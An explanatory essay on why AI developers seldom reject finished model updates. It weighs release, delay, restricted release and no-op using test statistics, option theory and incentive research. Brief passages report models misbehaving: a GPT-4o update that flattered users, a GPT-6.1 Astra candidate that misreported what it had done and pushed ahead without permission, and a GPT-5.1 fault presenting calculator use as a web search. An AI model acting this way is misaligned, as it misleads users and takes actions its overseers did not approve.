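# Why AI developers rarely decide not to ship a model update

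## How a model update is made, and what it means not to ship it

Companies that make AI chatbots and coding assistants change the underlying model several times a year. These models are large language models, which are programs that produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers ("weights") that the developer sets by training. Engineers train a new version, colleagues test it, and then someone decides whether to release it to users. The new version is a *candidate update* until that decision is made, and the version users already have is the *current model*.

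Rejecting a candidate update takes no engineering, because the current model keeps running if nobody does anything. Even so, there are few public examples of a developer finishing and testing a candidate, then deciding to keep the current model.

### From base model to candidate

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the model's first year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company makes these updates. OpenAI wrote it after it had to withdraw an update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

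Each model update starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and adds new *post-training*. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses, which come from people or from existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

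How the updated model behaves depends heavily on the choice of reward signals. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. These aims can conflict, so the weight given to each signal also matters, and adding a new signal reduces the share of the others.

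An update usually contains more than one change. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them in a single model, which becomes the candidate for release. The developer learns little from the separate tests about how the changes interact, and ten adjustments make forty-five pairs, not counting larger groups. If nine of the adjustments are good and one is bad, the developer can't release just the nine. It can accept the whole candidate, reject it, or train another.

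The company then reviews the candidate. In *offline evaluations*, it runs the model on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and uses the scores to estimate usefulness. Experts on the staff also talk at length with the model, looking for anything that feels wrong; OpenAI informally calls this "vibe checks". The company runs safety tests as well. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and does red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, the company runs an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small number of randomly chosen users and comparing their behaviour with that of the rest. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

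Few of these tests can stop a release by themselves. Those that can are called *blocking evaluations*. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. The company also tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. After the withdrawal, it promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

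Everything else informs the judgement about whether to ship, which can be difficult when the evidence conflicts. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in offline tests, and users in the A/B test liked it, but a few experienced testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released the update and then withdrew it.

### Release, delay, restricted release and no-op

The simplest outcome is a *release*. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, then the everyday model in ChatGPT, with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety document a developer publishes alongside a model), reports that Sol cut factual errors by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts. Sol also scored 54.0 out of 100 on a test of medical questions for clinicians, up from 38.4. But it had a *regression*, something a candidate does worse than the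 current model. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol broke OpenAI's policies significantly more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had seen no such increase in its experiments with real users, so it released the model and committed to keep monitoring the problem. The simulated conversations were deliberately hard and do not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, but a trial with real users can easily miss a rare harm.

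In a *delay*, the developer decides to release the candidate later, after more testing or with better safeguards. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it had concluded could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had held back parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. OpenAI had planned throughout to release Astra, and began doing so on September 3.

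A *restricted release* gives the new version to selected users only. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government and published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It already planned to make the models generally available within weeks, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed with the wider launch on July 9. A model can have both a delay and a restricted release. After its delay, GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

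The remaining outcome is the *no-op*, a deliberate decision after review to keep the current model and release nothing. The term comes from computing, where it means an instruction that changes nothing. A month in which no candidate was ready does not count, because nobody decided anything. Neither does an experiment that engineers abandon before it becomes part of a candidate. Leaving a product out of an update because the update was meant for another product is not a no-op either. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in August, it left the version in its coding tool Codex unchanged because it had built the new one for everyday chats. That was a choice about where the update belonged, not a decision to reject a candidate for Codex after review.

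GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a developer deciding not to ship an update. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but dropped the plan on September 28. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI turned to the safety of future models instead. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

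Seven weeks later OpenAI launched a successor, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That does not turn the September decision into a delay, if a delay means releasing the same candidate later. A model with new training is a new candidate and has to qualify for release separately. The distinction is less clear when the new candidate is the old one with a little extra training. The best guide then is what the developer decided at the time, and on Zeff's account OpenAI had decided to move on from the earlier candidate.

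A company that decides not to ship a model update may already be using the model internally, and any risks from that use remain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate sections on research, internal deployment and external deployment.

*Rollback* comes after these four outcomes because it is a remedy for a release that went wrong. The developer returns users to the earlier version. OpenAI began rolling back its April 2025 update three days after finishing the release, and the switch took about 24 hours. Being able to roll back is a fair argument for releasing in doubtful cases, at least where a fault would show up quickly. The argument is weaker where the fault is hard to notice, and a rollback cannot undo conversations people have already had.

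### Why the labels matter

News reports often blur these outcomes. On the evening of September 28, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The CBS News headline, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, left open whether the model might still come, although the summary beneath it made clear that OpenAI had chosen not to release it. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the same decision as a delay, so readers could reasonably have expected GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later.

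People also make the opposite mistake and take a delay or a restricted release for a refusal. Most of the "holds" that made news in 2026 were delays or restricted releases. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both reached the public. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's first, limited phase with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most capable cybersecurity models for vetted users. These are real precautions, and some of them take time and cost the companies money. But the developers had still chosen to release the models, and only had to decide when and to whom. Anyone who counted these cases as no-ops would conclude that developers turn down finished models fairly often. Zeff, by contrast, called the GPT-6.1 decision a rare case of a major developer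 dropping a release over safety.

### Routine updates and launches

OpenAI launched a much more capable model with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Most updates are smaller. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a running list of the company's safety documents, has two entries for updates to one model, GPT-6 Luna, in October 2026 alone.

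Users miss much less when a developer holds back a routine update than when it holds back a launch. If OpenAI had declined one of those Luna updates, users would have kept a model that was a few weeks old and missed a modest improvement, probably only for a short time until another candidate came along. When a developer declines a launch, users may go without abilities that the current model does not have at all. With Astra, these included finding security flaws so that defenders could repair them before attackers found them. The possible harm from a launch is also larger, since the same skill is useful to attackers. The right choice depends on the balance between these benefits and harms.

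GPT-6.1 Astra falls somewhere in between. It was more capable than the model it would have replaced, but GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so customers already had a recent and very strong model. Declining to ship 6.1 therefore meant giving up less than declining to ship GPT-6 Astra would have. Developers give up even less when they decline to ship small updates that pose no dramatic danger. Hardly anyone outside the company would notice these decisions, and they get the least public discussion.

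### Too rare, or just rare?

Two questions follow. Do developers choose the no-op less often than they should? And if they do, why?

The rarity of decisions not to ship does not by itself show a fault in how developers decide. The public record is probably incomplete. OpenAI said it had released five major GPT-4o updates but did not say how many candidates it had turned down, and a company that drops a weak candidate has little reason to announce it. The low number may also be right. Developers can discard bad adjustments before they build a candidate, and if most of the candidates they do build are better than the current model, a careful developer will ship nearly every time. Evidence of a fault might be a case in which a developer shipped an update even though the evidence favoured the current model, or a sign that developers tend to ship when the evidence is evenly balanced. If there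 is such a fault, the cause might be commercial pressure, the way people judge action and inaction, or tests that detect benefits more readily than harms.

Medicine is a useful comparison because patients and colleagues expect doctors to do something, and the benefits of a treatment are often easier to see than its harms. The comparison is limited because a doctor usually decides for one patient, who can refuse, while a developer may change the model for millions of people at once and has competitors about to release their own models.

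## When keeping the current model is the better choice

Whether developers keep the current model too rarely depends on how often keeping it would be the better choice. A developer can largely calculate which choice is better from how likely the candidate is to be an improvement, how large the improvement would be, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How far to trust a good test result

Suppose a developer tests a hundred candidates, and twenty are better than the current model. The test has 80% power, so it detects four in five real improvements. Its false-positive rate is 5%, so it also passes one in twenty of the candidates that are no better. Sixteen of the twenty better candidates pass, along with four of the other eighty, so 80% of the candidates that pass are better than the current model. If only ten of the hundred are better, eight of them pass along with four or five others,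 and the share falls to 64%.

When a test has a 5% false-positive rate, the share of passes that are false can be much higher than 5%. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) found the mistaken belief that a pass is 95% certain in books on A/B testing and in the documentation of a company that sells testing software. The paper's method gives somewhat better figures than the ones above. It counts only 2.5% as false improvements, because the usual 5% test also flags candidates that look worse, and this makes a pass right 89% of the time in the first case and 78% in the second. But these figures assume a large enough test. At 20% power, with one candidate in ten truly better, more than half of the passes are false. Repeated attempts also make a false pass more likely. A developer that adjusts a useless candidate and tests it five times, at a 5% false-positive rate, has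 a 23% chance of at least one pass.

It is unclear what share of candidate AI models are better than the current one. Published success rates at software firms range from 8% to a third, but those firms were mostly testing single ideas, whereas an AI developer has usually tested the parts of a candidate before combining them. If half of all candidates are better than the current model, a candidate that passes the test is better 94% of the time. Failing the test is also evidence that a candidate is not better. In the case with twenty good candidates, eighty candidates fail, and only four of those are better than the current model.

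A false positive may also do little harm, since the candidate may still be as good as the current model. *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) argues that companies can ship ordinary product changes on weak evidence because "user metrics optimization is not a drug trial". The decision should depend on the benefit of being right, the consequences of being wrong and the prior chance of success. The paper's argument is sound when the worst outcome is a wasted release, but not when a candidate might do serious harm that the test did not measure.

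Even a candidate that is better than the current model will usually be less good than its test result suggests. Developers ship the candidates that score highest, and some of those scored high partly by luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish it from regret, which is the loss from choosing a worse option than the best one available. If a candidate measures 2 units better than the current model but is really 1 unit better, the developer has overstated the gain by 1 unit but has no regret, because the candidate was still the right choice. The winner's curse alone is therefore not a reason to keep the current model. It matters when the gain must outweigh something else, such as a risk or the cost of switching.

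The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves the measured gain towards what candidates typically achieve. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a version for experiments at Meta. If true gains centre on zero, the basic formula is:

estimated true gain = measured gain × v ÷ (v + s²)

Here v is the variance of true gains across candidates, and s is the standard error of the test, a measure of its noise. If a candidate has a measured gain of 2 units a day, and v and s both equal 1, the result just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the estimated true gain is 2 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 unit a day. With four times as many users in the test, s would fall to 0.5 and the estimate would rise to 1.6.

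Mudd and colleagues let v grow with the measured gain, so very large gains shrink very little. In the same example, a measured gain of 10 would shrink to about 9.6, compared with 5 under the basic formula. Kohavi and colleagues are more suspicious of very large gains, which in their experience usually come from mistakes, and they advise repeating the test. The two positions are compatible because shrinkage corrects for luck but not for mistakes in running the experiment.

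### Weighing a hidden harm

Suppose that candidate, with its estimated gain of 1 unit a day, will have a successor ready in 60 days. If nothing goes wrong, releasing it gains 60 units. But it has a 5% chance of causing a harm the tests did not measure, which would subtract 40 units for every day it lasts. The numbers are invented, and a unit can be anything the developer cares about.

If the developer would find the harm and roll back in 3 days, the expected harm is 5% × 40 × 3 = 6 units, and shipping now is worth 60 − 6 = 54. (A rollback would also end the gain, lowering this to about 51, but the rest of the example ignores that.) If the harm would go unnoticed for all 60 days, the expected harm is 120 units and shipping now is worth 60 − 120 = −60. The developer could instead hold the candidate for 14 days and run a test that always finds the harm. That leaves 46 days of use and a 95% chance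 that the candidate is clean, so holding is worth 0.95 × 46 = 43.7. Keeping the current model is worth zero because it is the baseline for the other options.

| Situation | Ship now | Hold for 14 days | No-op |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm found in 3 days | 54 | 43.7 | 0 |
| Harm unseen for 60 days | −60 | 43.7 | 0 |
| Harm unseen, and the extra test cannot find it | −60 | −46 | 0 |
| Gain of only 0.05 a day, harm found in 3 days | −3 | 2.2 | 0 |

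The first two rows differ only in how quickly the developer would notice the harm. Each extra day before the developer notices lowers the result by 2 units on average. Shipping now is better than the hold if the developer notices the harm within 8 days. If the developer notices only after 30 days, shipping is worse than keeping the current model.

The no-op is best only in special conditions. In the third row, the developer learns nothing from two more weeks of testing, so the hold only shortens the time that users are exposed. If the extra test caught slightly more than half of such harms, the hold would again be better than the no-op. In the last row, the gain is close to zero. The hold is worth 2.2 units before the cost of the test, so the developer should keep the current model if two weeks of staff and computer time cost more than that.

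A short wait for the next candidate has a similar effect. If the next candidate were due in 20 days, a 14-day hold would leave only 6 days of use, worth 5.7 units. So a developer that trains new models quickly, as OpenAI did after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, gives up little by not shipping one.

The 5% is the least reliable number in the example, because nobody can measure the probability of an unmeasured harm. The decision also depends heavily on it. If the harm would go unnoticed for 60 days, shipping is better than the no-op only when the probability is below 2.5%, and better than the hold only when it is below about 0.6%. A developer can hardly tell such small probabilities apart by judgement.

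An A/B test often won't settle whether to ship an update, because a test large enough to confirm the benefit can be much too small to detect a rare harm. Under a rule of thumb from Kohavi and colleagues, the number of users needed in each group is 16 times the variance of the measure, divided by the square of the smallest change the test should detect. Detecting a rise in an approval rate from 50% to 51% takes about 40,000 users in each group. Detecting that a serious harm has doubled from one user in 10,000 to two takes about 160,000.

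OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an easier way to resolve some of the doubt. The company takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last answer from each and has the candidate write a new one. It then searches the new answers for misbehaviour and estimates how common each kind would be after release. OpenAI checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and at worst by a factor of about ten. The method would also have caught a fault in GPT-5.1 that reached users, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search.

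If such a replay took two days and always found the harm, holding the candidate would be worth 0.95 × 58 = 55.1 units, slightly more than shipping at once even when the developer could roll back in three days. But a replay can miss the harm. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and people may use a new model differently from the old one.

### The value of waiting

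Economists have a general theory of when to act and when to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386, because the firm avoids a loss if the price falls. The difference of $86 is the value of being able to wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost in the first year would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

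Waiting has this value only if the investment is hard to undo and the firm can postpone it. If a firm had to build today or never, it should build today. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later wrote a book on the theory, *Investment under Uncertainty*, in which they stress that waiting can give a firm better information but never complete information.

A model release that the developer can reverse in 3 days is a bit like a factory that the firm can sell back at nearly full price, so waiting has little value. If the harm would stay hidden, the release is much harder to undo in practice, even if the developer has the power to roll it back. The comparison fails in one respect, because the firm in Pindyck's example learns the price of widgets just by waiting a year, while a developer that delays a candidate for two weeks learns nothing about it unless somebody runs a test that could find the harm.

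The theory also favours delay more often than the no-op. As long as further testing might reveal something useful without too much effort, a developer that declines outright gives up an option that still has value. This may partly explain why even careful developers usually delay a doubtful model rather than drop it. But the option doesn't last. Pindyck gives the example of a patent about to expire, and a candidate model loses most of its value once a better one is ready.

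### What a change costs users

The example so far assumes that switching models has no drawbacks, but it does for a company that has built a product on a model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes Tursio, a search application for businesses, whose developers had written their instructions to the model so carefully that GPT-4-32k passed their whole test suite. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Those few failures were enough to break Tursio's automated process for building and releasing its software.

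A newer model can be better on average and still get things wrong that its predecessor got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such a case a *negative flip*. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), who studied models that grade search results in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, advise users to check their instructions again whenever the model changes, which leaves the work to customers. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers publish release notes but rarely say what has become worse, so customers often find out when something fails.

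Replacing a model means some users lose one they had learned to work with or were fond of. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts. Users described the time they had spent learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and 27% of the posts expressed some form of attachment, such as companionship. Paying customers objected to losing the choice of model. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), found complaints about short notice, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. People who join a protest are not typical users, and these posts can't show how many others preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change.

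Suppose users lose 10 units each time they have to adapt to a new model. Shipping the candidate with a 3-day rollback is then worth 44 units instead of 54, still far better than keeping the current model. But a candidate that gains only 0.1 unit a day brings 6 units in 60 days, which is less than the 10 lost by switching, so releasing it would be a mistake even if it had no hidden harm. Skipping a minor candidate and waiting for the next one also lets users adapt once instead of twice.

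A developer can avoid some of this downside by keeping the old model available alongside the new one. Sheng and Lu also tested a system that sends a request back to the old model when the new one seems likely to get it wrong. The system is an early demonstration, and no single warning sign worked for every task or pair of models.

### The case for shipping

People who favour shipping think this way of counting leaves out the main benefit. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out their case, arguing that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to arrive in a single leap, which is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a long series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next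 one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this approach *iterative deployment*. Releasing models in steps shows the company how people use and misuse them, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit sooner.

Developers can learn things from a release that they would miss in testing, because testers can't imagine everything that millions of people will do with a model. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 only after users' reactions convinced it to. If these lessons make several later models safer, the release may be worth much more than its 60 units.

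But a developer can learn from a release only if it notices what goes wrong. A problem that stays hidden for 60 days harms users just as much, and the developer learns nothing from it in that time. A developer that declines a small update can also keep learning from the current model, which is still in use.

Delaying an update also keeps its improvements from users. If OpenAI had tested the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for two more weeks, ChatGPT users would have spent those weeks getting the factual errors it corrected. This harm is easy to overlook, since nobody can identify which users got a wrong answer because of the delay.

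A no-op can also delay repairs, because developers often use updates to fix faults in the current model. Suppose the candidate in the example also repairs a fault that reduces the model's value to users by 2 units a day. Its gain is then 3 units a day, and shipping is worth 180 − 120 = 60 units even if the hidden harm goes undetected the whole time, so the no-op would clearly be wrong. The 14-day hold would still be better, at 131 units. Developers could avoid some of these dilemmas by shipping urgent repairs separately, so that users don't have to accept a new candidate to get them.

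Critics think OpenAI asks for too much proof of danger. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, argued that the company's statement favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of an immediate danger (Fortune, March 2025). The worked example supports this objection, because a 5% chance of harm falls far short of incontrovertible evidence but is enough to make shipping the worst choice when the harm would stay hidden.

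The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. Nobody could learn from such a mistake or roll it back. The argument is strong for a model that could plausibly be that dangerous, but it has little bearing on a routine chatbot update.

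In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits. The later statement allows that the risks of some future model may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case the company would look for safeguards, limit the model to trusted users, or release tools that the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. Only the last option comes close to not shipping the model.

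### Releases that a developer cannot take back

Users get an update's improvements and fixes whether or not the developer can roll it back. Quick rollback matters because it limits the harm the update might do them. It matters more in iterative deployment, where the developer releases a model partly to find out what is wrong with it.

Rolling back an update quickly helps little when the damage is immediate. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files or sends private data to a stranger, the developer may detect the fault within an hour and still regret the release.

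The case for holding back a model is strongest when its weights will be downloadable, because the developer can't withdraw them. In July 2025 OpenAI was about to release an *open-weight* model, which anyone could copy and run on their own computers, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a statement quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI released the model in August (Fortune, 2025), so this was a delay rather than a decision not to ship.

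For such a model, finding the harm in 3 days doesn't make shipping worth 54 units. The developer can publish a warning and a better version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one, and the harm may continue long after the 60 days are over. Testing is also harder. OpenAI's statement says a developer should consider how a malicious person might modify the weights, including by further training, so testing the model as released is not enough. Both the hold and the no-op become more attractive because more is at stake and the doubt is harder to resolve. The permanence does benefit users who rely on a downloaded model, because they can keep it for as long as they like.

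## Competition, careers and credit: why a developer may ship anyway

The calculations so far compare what users gain and lose. But a developer also has a business to protect, and the people who decide on a release have careers, so they may ship a candidate even when the current model would be better for users. Economists have studied similar conflicts for decades, though some economic models fit AI updates better than others.

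### The race to be first

A company that fears losing to a rival may take a risk it would otherwise refuse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

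Suppose two teams are competing, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both begin with full safety and have an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, a gain of 0.01. The cut also creates a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005, so the team gains overall. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until safety, s, reaches 0.5. At that point half of all wins end in disaster, so a win is worth half as much and a further cut would gain nothing. Both teams would have been better off if they had kept full safety.

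Other values in Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, still with µ = 1, give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

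In these examples, a disaster becomes more likely with more rivals, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skip precautions, and AI developers can judge how close their rivals are from the models those rivals release. The danger falls when caution has less effect on speed relative to skill. If µ were 2, two teams with no information would take full precautions even with e at 1.

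The race model fits a routine update poorly. Its teams compete for a single prize, whereas a developer whose rival releases a better coding assistant can catch up with its next release. A disaster in the race model is also equally bad for every team, while a faulty chatbot update mostly hurts the company that shipped it. Both differences give developers more reason for caution than the table suggests. The race model better describes a launch that might give one company a lasting lead.

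### Rewarding what a manager can measure

Competition between companies is only part of the explanation, because employees also respond to what their own company rewards. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how to pay an employee with several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

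Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal argument concerns a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not how carefully the contractor works. Without any care, the job is worthless. The contractor will work for a certain amount of time without a bonus, and doesn't mind how that time is divided between speed and care. Once the homeowner offers a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee, even though finishing on time is valuable.

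Suppose an engineer at an AI developer is happy to work 40 hours a week, divided between raising a candidate model's test scores and looking for faults that no test covers. The value of the work is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the engineer splits the time evenly and produces 20 × 20 = 400. With a bonus for test scores, the engineer works 50 hours, all of them on the scores, and produces 50 × 0 = 0.

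The example exaggerates, since most engineers care about their work and would keep looking for some faults whatever the bonus. Research cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom suggests that employers take the problem seriously. It found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. But this research is about how firms organise work, so it doesn't show how much damage a badly chosen bonus does.

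Launch dates, test scores and user numbers are easy to measure, but a harm that nobody has thought to test for is not. A team whose managers judge it by its launches will therefore put most of its effort into launching. One remedy is to weaken the bonuses tied to launches. Another is to have some employees do the tasks that are easy to measure and others do the rest. An AI developer could give the search for faults to reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on launches, although this would achieve little if the people deciding on a release could ignore their findings.

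### No credit for prevented problems

If a developer declines to ship a harmful update, nobody sees the harm that users avoided, but colleagues know exactly which improvements didn't ship. Everyone can see the fix if the developer instead ships the update and withdraws it within a day.

Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* from an engineer at a car company. Over a decade they did more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors. Most of the organisations rewarded people more for solving a crisis at the last minute than for preventing one. Those who earned the rewards rose to senior positions, where they were likely to promote others like themselves.

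Shortcuts can also appear to work. Suppose managers pressure each worker to put in six more productive hours a week. The workers find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and the other four by dropping training and maintenance. Managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude that the staff had not been trying hard enough, which overestimates the effect of pressure by a factor of three. When equipment starts to fail months later, they may respond with more pressure. An AI developer that shortens its testing could make the same mistake. It meets the launch date immediately but may not discover a missed fault for months, and until then each quick launch seems to show that the longer tests were unnecessary.

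Pressure also discourages employees from reporting problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hid known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first. In a software company with that culture, the person deciding whether to ship an update might never hear about the defects that are the best reason to hold it back.

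These are case studies of manufacturing and product development, so they show how the problem arises better than how common it is. One exception is that OpenAI received some public credit, including from Jackson, for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI had announced that decision, and a developer that quietly turns down a minor update can't expect similar praise.

### Being wrong alone

Executives may also worry about how a decision will look if it turns out badly. In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers who care about their reputations sometimes copy other managers and ignore their own information.

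In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each has some private evidence about whether it will succeed. That evidence is useful if the manager is able and noise if not, but neither manager knows which kind they are. Employers see both decisions and the result, and use them to judge each manager's ability. The managers care only about that judgement. Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able managers "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*, so they tend to see the same evidence and make the same mistakes.

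Suppose half of all managers are able, and all of those have the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time. The rest might as well toss a coin. The first manager invests, but the second has evidence against the project. Since the two pieces of evidence are equally reliable, the project now has an even chance of success. If employers assume that each decision reflects the manager's own evidence, they will estimate the chance that the second manager is able as follows:

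| Second manager's decision | If it proves right | If it proves wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first manager | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Go against the first manager | 53% | 13% | 33% |

The second manager's reputation starts at 50%. It barely falls if both managers are wrong, but it is nearly destroyed if only the second is wrong. Even being right alone leaves the second manager with a lower reputation than being right together, because able managers usually agree, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is not able. The second manager therefore copies the first. Once employers expect this, they learn nothing from the second decision and the manager's reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than the 33% from dissenting. The company loses the second manager's evidence.

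Scharfstein and Stein thought this result required able managers to make the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. Suppose everyone initially gives the project a 60% chance of success. The first manager's good evidence and the second's bad evidence cancel out, leaving the chance at 60%. If the second manager wants to look right, he will invest, even if success would earn the company $1 million and failure would lose it $2 million, an expected loss of $200,000.

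*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* tested a version of the theory by comparing stock-market analysts who had won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The results were broadly consistent with the prediction that a better reputation makes people less likely to follow the crowd. If the same is true of AI developers, a leading company can decide not to ship a model more easily than one that is still trying to prove itself.

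The theory applies best to decisions that many developers face together, such as how long to test or whether to let a model act without asking permission. An executive who demands three months of testing while rivals take three weeks could look foolish if nothing goes wrong. The theory applies less well to a fault in one company's update. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, no other company had made the same release, so OpenAI had nobody to share the blame with.

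### How drug companies decide when to stop

We can test some of these ideas in drug development, where companies must repeatedly decide whether to continue with a product when reasonable people disagree about what the evidence shows. A company can stop after any phase of trials. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe, usually on fewer than 30 patients. Phase II also tests whether it works, and Phase III may involve thousands of people.

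*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) used 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002 to compare established firms, which had many drugs, with young firms that had no product on the market and only one or two in development. An established firm that drops a drug can move its money and staff to another, while a young firm that does so may have to close.

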